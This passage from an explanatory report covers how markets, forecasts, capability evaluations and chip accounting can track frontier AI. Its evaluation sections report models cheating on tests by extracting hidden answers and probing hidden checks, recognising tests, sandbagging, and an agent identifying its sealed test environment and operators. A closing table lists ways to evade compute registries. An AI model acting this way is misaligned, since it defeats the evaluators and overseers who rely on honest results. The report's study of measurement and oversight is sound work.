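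The formula predicts the opposite if investors saw the releases as a sign of faster growth or greater danger. Taken literally, a simple model of this kind implies that each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, assuming a risk aversion of 2, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. They conclude that investors take AI's economy-wide effects seriously, but that the data aren't enough to determine which effects investors have in mind.

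Even that conclusion is somewhat fragile. The study uses a window of 30 days on either side of each of 30 releases, so an average trading day falls into more than two windows, and in 2025 into nearly four. It separates the overlapping effects by assuming that they add together. Leaving out any single date makes little difference, but the result is no longer significant when some combinations of two or three dates are left out.

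The result also depends on which developers are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) replicated the fall in yields with an earlier version of the study, but found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. With those releases included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around faster-than-expected releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

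If 30 releases had each permanently lowered long-term real rates by 0.1 points, their combined effect would be a fall of about three points. The 30-year real rate instead rose by more than one point between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Other forces may have outweighed the effect of AI. The study also follows the falls for only six weeks, so they may have been temporary.

### What could break the link

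The most serious objection is that AI could make the owners of chips and shares rich while wages fall. Many households would then expect to be poorer and save more, which would push interest rates down. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have more influence on asset prices, so their wish to save less would dominate, and that growth of 30% could not happen without benefiting almost everyone.

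Later work has weakened this reply. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper in which the economist Caleb Maresca models investors with different incomes and assets. In his baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares grows from 6% to more than 20%. That would fit the bond study. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that rates rise instead, because each household's share of AI's income depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households race to accumulate wealth beforehand. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on an assumption about distribution that no monitor can check in advance.

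Uncertainty about growth also lowers interest rates, because people save more as a precaution. The fuller formula for the rate therefore subtracts half the variance of growth times the square of risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the rate, while a standard deviation of ten points in growth subtracts two. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that changes in uncertainty explain their results, at least within their simple model.

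Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If AI mostly gives people new goods to buy, money may stay as valuable to them as before, and the prospect of growth would not discourage saving, although the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

Another objection is that few investors trade on the idea. Chow and colleagues answer that the potential profit is large enough that somebody should. They estimate that if long-term rates ought to be three percentage points higher, investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against US Treasuries alone. But that bet could lose money for years before it paid off, and it would never pay off if AI killed everyone before the market noticed. Investors who expect AI to be hugely profitable can buy shares in AI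 companies instead. Bond prices may therefore reflect little of what the people who think most about AI believe.

Finally, market prices may be wrong, or may not reflect information that only the developers have. Chow and colleagues think traders are usually good at finding things out. They cite the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed that shares of lithium producers had risen by 461% after hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the use of lithium was secret. This is a single success, and the secret was about a device that already existed. There is little evidence on how well market prices predict anything 30 years ahead, and Chow and colleagues list this as a subject for future research.

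### What share prices and credit add

Share prices respond to AI news more visibly than interest rates do, but they are harder to interpret. A standard formula shows one reason:

share price = next year's dividend ÷ (discount rate − dividend growth)

A share with a $5 annual dividend that grows 2% a year is worth $100 at a discount rate of 7%. Suppose AI raises growth to 3%. With a risk aversion of 2, interest rates rise by two points, so the discount rate becomes 9% and the share falls to about $83 despite the faster growth. A chipmaker's share price would probably rise, because its profits may grow much faster than the economy.

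Some investors may also buy AI shares as protection against losing their jobs to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) suggests that this could make the shares expensive, although the risk of extinction could partly offset the premium. So a high price might reflect fear of AI as well as optimism about profits.

A fall in share prices is no easier to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists a catastrophic AI failure, a regulatory shock and disappointing returns as possible triggers of a crash. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) adds that when investors have already priced in extreme success, slower growth is enough to bring prices down, even if no company fails. An analyst would therefore need other evidence to explain a sudden drop like Nvidia's in January 2025. Prices can also move without any new facts about AI. The host of the Mercatus Center interview recalls that shares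 fell in February 2026 after a viral essay by Citrini imagined mass white-collar layoffs by 2028, though he says the connection is only alleged.

A company's bonds and credit-default swaps show how likely investors think it is to fail to repay its debts. A credit-default swap is a kind of insurance. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. Chow and colleagues use this approximation for government debt, and it works for companies too:

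probability of default = 1 − exp(−spread × years ÷ (1 − share recovered after default))

If a developer's five-year spread is 1% and lenders expect to recover 60% of their money, the implied probability of default over five years is about 12%. If they expect to recover 40%, it is 8%. Both figures include a reward for bearing risk, so the true probability is probably lower. A monitor could treat a rising spread as a warning that a developer may soon struggle to pay for its data centres, but could not tell from it whether the developer's models had become more dangerous.

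Investors don't bear most of the danger from AI. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion a year. Shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion a year. The rest falls on the public or on the government, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls society's insurer of last resort.

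The risk of human extinction does not affect credit spreads. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, a company bond and a Treasury bond maturing on the same day both lose 10% of their value. The spread is the difference between their yields, so the risk cancels out. This follows from a result that Andrews and Farboodi use to separate extreme outcomes from ordinary changes in expectations.

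### Does any price track a laboratory's risk?

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) borrows ideas from bank regulation but warns that the analogy partly fails because AI laboratories lack a price signal that banks have. A bank's creditors and trading partners constantly adjust their terms as its risk changes.

Investors continually reprice the financial risk of some companies that develop AI. Shares in Alphabet, which owns Google's AI laboratory, trade every working day, and Meta has sold a bond of about $27 billion, according to Halperin. But Alphabet's share price depends heavily on advertising, which makes it a less clear signal of AI progress. A privately held developer's valuation is updated less often, mainly when the company raises money or existing holders sell.

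The claim is much more convincing if "risk" means danger to the public, which Mehta's scheme is meant to control. If creditors priced that danger, spreads might widen when AI advances faster than expected. Andrews and Farboodi found that spreads on investment-grade corporate bonds widened significantly around the slower-than-expected releases and narrowed slightly, if at all, around the faster ones. Companies of all kinds issue those bonds, so this is only indirect evidence, but the reaction looks more like concern about profits than about safety. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 index showed a lasting pattern around either group of releases.

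*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), a partial counterexample, measures how strongly shares respond to several kinds of AI-risk news. Of four such factors, only one was significantly related to returns in all ten versions of the model. Investors may therefore demand compensation for some AI risks, but these are risks to the value of their shares. A liability insurer would have more reason to price harm to other people, but insurers usually revise premiums at renewal and limit what they will pay.

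### Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Forecasting questions can be about AI itself, unlike shares or bonds. In a prediction market such as Kalshi, traders buy contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by its users, who do not bet, while Manifold's users bet with play money. Chow and colleagues stress that the usual argument for trusting market prices, that someone would profit by correcting them, does not apply to Metaculus or Manifold.

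Forecasting markets that use real money have their own drawbacks when the event is far away. At 4% interest, a dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so even a trader who is certain of the outcome won't pay more than 68 cents for a contract that pays a dollar then, unless the market pays interest on the stake. A contract that pays out if humans go extinct would be worthless even to traders who predicted it correctly, because they wouldn't be alive to collect.

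The best-known Metaculus question on general AI had a median of October 2032 on 26 July 2026, according to the site's list of questions. To count, a single system must show general robotic abilities, do well on a set of knowledge tests and pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the date even if software had already become dangerous. A separate question about "weakly general" AI had a median of August 2028, so the choice of definition shifts the forecast by about four years.

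Two questions on the same site can give opposite impressions of the same event. Metaculus also has a question on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, and the forecast has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023. Around the 13 releases that pushed the forecast date for general AI later, this probability rose three times and fell once. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were still good news, but less good, which might explain why bond yields did not rise.

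A forecast that general AI will arrive in the early 2030s can be consistent with a real interest rate of 2.75%, because the rate reflects expected economic growth rather than the arrival date itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a group of sceptics who mainly doubt that general AI would transform the economy quickly, not that it will arrive. They could accept an arrival date of 2032 and still expect ordinary growth. The Metaculus question on when world output will first grow by more than 30% in a year is the closest to the interest-rate argument. It had 144 participants in June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 for the question about general AI.

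## What do capability evaluations measure, and what do they miss?

Capability evaluations test AI models directly, whereas market prices and forecasts show what people expect of AI. A monitor could use a benchmark index, which combines many test scores into one number, or a task-length measure, which expresses ability in hours of human work. It could also use dangerous-capability tests, which show whether a model can do something harmful, such as take over a company's network.

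### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Few models have scores on every test, so Epoch works out how hard the tests are from the models with scores on more than one. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test and 40% on a new one, while model B scores 70% on the new test and has no score on the old one. The new test is evidently harder, and B would probably score higher than A on the old one too.

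Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The order depends on the subject. Astra's 170 in mathematics is a record, but in software engineering it scores 164 to Fable's 167. Anyone monitoring whether AI can speed up AI research should probably give more weight to the software score.

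The index also depends on statistical choices. Epoch recently adopted a Bayesian model, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects to how the method handles perfect scores. Statistical models of this kind usually link ability to scores with an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%. A perfect score would therefore imply unlimited ability, so the statistician has to replace it with a lower one. On a standard logistic curve, choosing 99.9% instead of 99% places an AI model about 50% further above the difficulty of the test. The choice matters more as more AI models get perfect scores.

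### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method as it stood before an update in November 2026. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its usual form, the curve is:

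probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × log₂(horizon ÷ task length)))

The fitting procedure finds the slope and horizon that best match the model's successes and failures. When a task is as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so METR calls this the 50% time horizon. If the slope is 0.7, the model has an 80% chance of completing tasks a quarter as long as the horizon and a 20% chance of completing tasks four times as long. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

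The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work alone. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

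METR published its new version on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These rounded press figures are less useful for comparing models than METR's own estimates, which include error ranges.

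METR's update also included work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ordinary work contains a lot of this kind of judgement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research, where the length of tasks completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. METR had already found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. For a monitor, the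 horizon is more reliable for measuring change on well-defined tasks than for forecasting which jobs AI can do.

### The UK's cyber ranges

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

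AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a cyber range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck, but even one success shows that a model can carry out the whole attack. The new Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

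The ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and AISI does not penalise a model for setting off alerts. The model also starts with access to the network. Completing a range therefore shows that a model can take over a small, undefended network once it has access, but not how well it would do against a bank with a security team.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, later reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

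### How measurement breaks at the frontier

To find a model's limit, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's limit at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the result was a statistical accident.

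Long tasks are scarce because evaluators have to write them, check them and pay experts to attempt them. In January, METR (2026) increased its stock of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. AISI has only six tasks of that length in the suite it uses to measure cyber time horizons. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite could not measure the limit of the model's ability.

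Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it slipped code into intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, and the last column of the table applies the same rules to an invented example in which a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four.

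| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval | Success rate in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | 7 of 10 (70%) |

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. When METR discarded such attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

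METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its judgement therefore relied partly on evidence from the company whose model it was testing. In July, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem extends beyond one model and one tester.

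### Results depend on software and budget

Evaluators connect a model to software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it use tools and manages its work. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with one harness and 99% with another, according to figures from the test's administrators reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Comparing the 99% with an older model's score on the first harness would greatly overstate the progress between the two models.

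The computing budget matters just as much. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model can read and write per task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising this limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% cyber horizon from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A low limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it hides the abilities that monitors worry about most.

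The measured speed of progress also depends on the token budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI keeps the lower limit for its long-running series because it wants comparable results and because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a time horizon. A monitor needs that series to follow the trend, and separate runs with large budgets to estimate how dangerous a model is now.

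### Models that evaluators never see

METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Its staff have limited time, and as of its results page's May 2026 update, they had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's consent, but those models lag behind the most capable closed models. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

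The best models may also be ones that only their developer can use. METR's investigators learned of three such models at Anthropic during an 11-week study. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that training finished between July and October 2026. All three were better than any public model, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

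Leaving out internal models can distort a trend as well as the latest value. Anthropic had estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the difference came from including unreleased models. Updates to a single model can matter too. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both cyber ranges was newer than the one AISI had tested before release.

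### Recognising a test and underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may hide what it can do by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, whereas successful cheating makes it look more capable.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but did not say in what share of runs. Any reported share would probably be an undercount, because evaluators can most easily count the runs in which a model writes down its suspicion. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off test environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a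 timeline of some of the institute's research.

Evaluators look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model, partly by reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped to show that sandbagging was unlikely. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. AISI has used an exercise modelled on an audit to test ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

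Reading a model's reasoning helps evaluators only if the model writes down what it is really doing. OpenAI avoids training its models against their written reasoning, since that could teach them to hide their intentions. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A clean test result could therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour, and METR thinks that finding out which would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

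### Who gets access before release

METR and AISI test models before release, with the developers' consent. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in 2024. The table lists the terms of METR's three main exercises in 2026.

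| Exercise | What METR received | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a "railfree" version and the models' raw reasoning | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI had to review and approve the post |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their reasoning, and non-public evidence about risks | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control |
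| Study of Anthropic | Training and compute data, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information |

OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. It still advises the public not to treat the exercise as robust oversight. The restrictions had a larger effect in the Anthropic study, where the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on those points.

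METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to models and free tokens. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* METR therefore doesn't rely on the companies it evaluates for income, but a developer that dislikes its findings could still refuse it access to the next model.

### What other inputs can supply

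Evaluators need a list of developers to test, and compute data can help produce one. Epoch AI estimates how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each use. Of these companies, SpaceXAI did not take part in the Frontier Risk Report, although it gave METR access for other work when it was called xAI. Epoch's list would not reveal a secret project, because it starts from known companies.

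Analysts can also use compute data to estimate how capable a model should be. Suppose that among recent models, ten times as much training compute usually goes with eight more points on a benchmark index. If a developer uses ten times as much as a rival but its model scores the same, the analyst needs to explain why it didn't score eight points higher. The developer may have wasted compute, submitted a weaker version or failed to bring out the model's full ability, or the model may be sandbagging. The analyst can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right, but can use it to decide which model to investigate further.

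This check is becoming harder to apply. The largest training run in Epoch's public data is for Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so either those models needed less compute or their training totals are not public. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a prediction based mainly on compute would have missed it.

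Finally, someone has to confirm that customers receive the model that the evaluators tested. An outsider testing a model over the internet can't see which file is running on the developer's machines. An auditor inside the company could compare the digital fingerprints of the tested and deployed files, which are short codes calculated from each file that change if the file is altered. Without that access, a tester can ask the public product the same questions and compare the scores, but might miss a small update. Even when the files match, customers with better software or a larger budget may get more out of the model than the evaluators did.

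## Can chips and clusters be counted?

Evaluators can't test a model that a developer keeps secret, but the developer still needs thousands of chips to train it. A monitor that knew where every advanced AI chip was could at least list the places where such training might be happening. No complete public list exists, but chipmakers, server makers and customs offices each hold records of part of a chip's journey. Researchers use the public records to estimate how many chips exist and who owns them. These estimates identify the biggest owners fairly well, but leave more than three million H100-equivalents without a named owner.

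### From the factory to the scrapyard

TSMC makes the processor for an Nvidia B200 on a silicon wafer, and the finished processor is packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The manufacturers know how many of these parts they make, but outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers estimates of how much wafer capacity, packaging and memory each chip designer uses. Analysts could use these estimates to spot an impossible sales figure, because Nvidia can't ship more chips than it has memory for.

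Nvidia often sells its chips to a server maker, such as Supermicro or Dell. The server maker assembles the chips into servers and sells them, sometimes through a distributor, to the company that will run them. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips it sold. All these firms keep invoices and serial numbers but seldom publish them.

When servers cross a border, the exporter and the importer declare them to customs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. But two countries' records of the same trade can differ widely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling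 might explain a gap like this, but so might differences in how the two customs offices classify goods.

Data centre operators know which servers they have installed, and listed companies sometimes publish totals. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. Chips are hardest to track at the end of their lives, when owners can scrap them or sell them through a broker without any public record.

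### Balancing the accounts

A monitor could check the world's chips as an accountant checks the stock in a warehouse:

produced − retired − located = unaccounted for

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. The conversion makes a large difference to measured growth. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, but their combined computing power doubled.

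The table applies the equation to the end of 2025. "Located" means only that Epoch can name an owner, since nobody has checked where all the chips are. The world total and the Chinese figure are the ones Koopmanschap and Barten used.

| End of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | 90% range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Sold since 2022 | 20.2 | – |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 | – |
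| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.55 | – |
| Chinese companies, through legal channels | 1.12 | – |
| Remainder | 3.4 | – |
| Smuggled to China (probably part of the remainder) | 0.66 | 0.29 to 1.6 |

The figure for the five hyperscalers comes from Epoch AI's estimate that they own 71% of the total. Dozens of neoclouds probably own much of the rest, along with companies such as Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents.

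The table leaves out retired chips. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, so some of those sold in 2022 are probably no longer in use. This omission hardly matters yet because sales have grown so fast. If sales grew sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold in each of the next two years, the chips sold in 2022 make up about 2% of the total, or 0.3 million H100-equivalents. Later, owners will retire millions of chips a year. A monitor will then need proof of destruction, because an owner could report chips as scrapped and keep using them.

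Chips in transit are a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. The other four million would have been in transit or waiting for installation. An inspector counting running machines would have missed them, even though they already had owners.

The production total also has a sizeable error. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total was about 0.85 million H100-equivalents too low, as much as CoreWeave's entire stock.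 Epoch suggests several explanations, such as overestimated Blackwell prices, but doesn't conclude which is correct.

An error in the total also affects the estimates for individual owners, because Epoch calculates most hyperscalers' Nvidia holdings as a share of Nvidia's sales. If the true total were 10% higher, the hyperscalers' estimated holdings would also rise, and the remainder would grow only to about 4 million. It would grow to 5.4 million if someone had counted the hyperscalers' chips independently. The equation can therefore reveal missing chips only if the count of located chips does not depend on the production total.

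CoreWeave's figure comes closer to an independent count. Epoch AI calculated it mainly from the company's disclosures of GPU numbers and power capacity, but used Nvidia's sales mix to work out which chips CoreWeave bought in 2025. Epoch AI then checked the result against revenue. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

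Accounts like these go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth has continued through 2026, the world has bought more AI compute this year than in all earlier years combined, so a list of owners from the end of 2025 now covers less than half of the total.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

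Epoch estimated the number in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted from legal supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two unproven cases account for most of them. Epoch then guessed what share of all diverted chips these cases represent. A share of 80% would imply a total of 375,000 and a share of 10% would imply three million, before adjusting for false allegations and chips that never reached China. Epoch's median guess is 25%, based partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. After all adjustments, this method gave a median estimate of 530,000.

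The second method starts with the sellers in China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000. The two methods' medians are close, but this is only mildly reassuring because the top of each method's range is about nine or ten times the bottom, and both methods use some of the same cases.

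Other estimates add little independent support. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, put the 2024 figure at about 140,000 chips and calculated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year (CNAS, 2025). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but it started from the CNAS figure. Epoch's second method also builds on CNAS's work.

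Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, shows how the accounting equation applies to a single company. According to press reports that Epoch quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the remaining 50,000 or so may have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, and Epoch's model allows that none went to China.

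### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting from cloud providers abroad. American export rules generally allowed this in early 2026, with restrictions on some customers and uses. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents from Oracle. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available for commercial rental, and uses this to set an upper limit on Chinese use. The true amount must be far lower, because OpenAI, Anthropic and thousands of other customers rent from the same pool.

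When ByteDance rents chips from Oracle, a registry of chip owners would show only Oracle. To identify the user, a monitor needs the cloud provider to verify and report its customers' identities, as banks do under know-your-customer rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without something like this, the American government cannot know how China is using compute.

Ownership data can be misleading in the United States too. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI. Epoch therefore publishes separate estimates of compute use and ownership (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the compute operating at the end of 2025. Google and Meta use many of their chips to recommend content and choose advertisements.

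### Counting clusters

A chip count doesn't show which chips can work together. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025, using company announcements, news reports and other public sources. They included a cluster if it had at least 1% of the computing power of the largest one known at the time.

According to Epoch AI's summary, the performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months and their purchase cost doubled every 13 months. Performance grew about 2.5-fold a year and purchase cost grew about 1.9-fold, so the price per unit of computing power fell by roughly a quarter each year. If these trends continued, the largest cluster in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of electricity.

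These rates come from a small part of the world's compute. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI* cites Epoch's documentation, which puts coverage at 10 to 20% of total cluster performance. Coverage of China is especially uncertain, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The newest clusters also seem to be missing. According to IFP, an American think tank, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Hopper chips, even though Blackwell chips already provided almost twice as much computing power worldwide.

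Epoch has continued the dataset under the name GPU Clusters, and its separate satellite-based database of data centres now covers much more of the world's capacity. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Total sales of new computing power have doubled every nine months, so the biggest sites are growing faster than the market.

### Registries of chips, clusters, uses and models

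Governments could replace much of this estimation by requiring companies to register what they own or do. The proposed registries cover different things, and each is vulnerable to a different kind of deception.

| Registry | Record | Possible deception |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Serial number, owner and site | Copy a serial number, or report a working chip as scrapped |
| Clusters | Number and type of networked chips at a site | Divide the chips among small sites and link them |
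| Uses: basic log | Type and length of each job | Describe training as inference |
| Uses: detailed training record | Code, data and saved stages of the model | Train on undeclared chips and leave out the run |
| Models | Training compute, data, hardware and test results | Keep the model internal, or understate its training |

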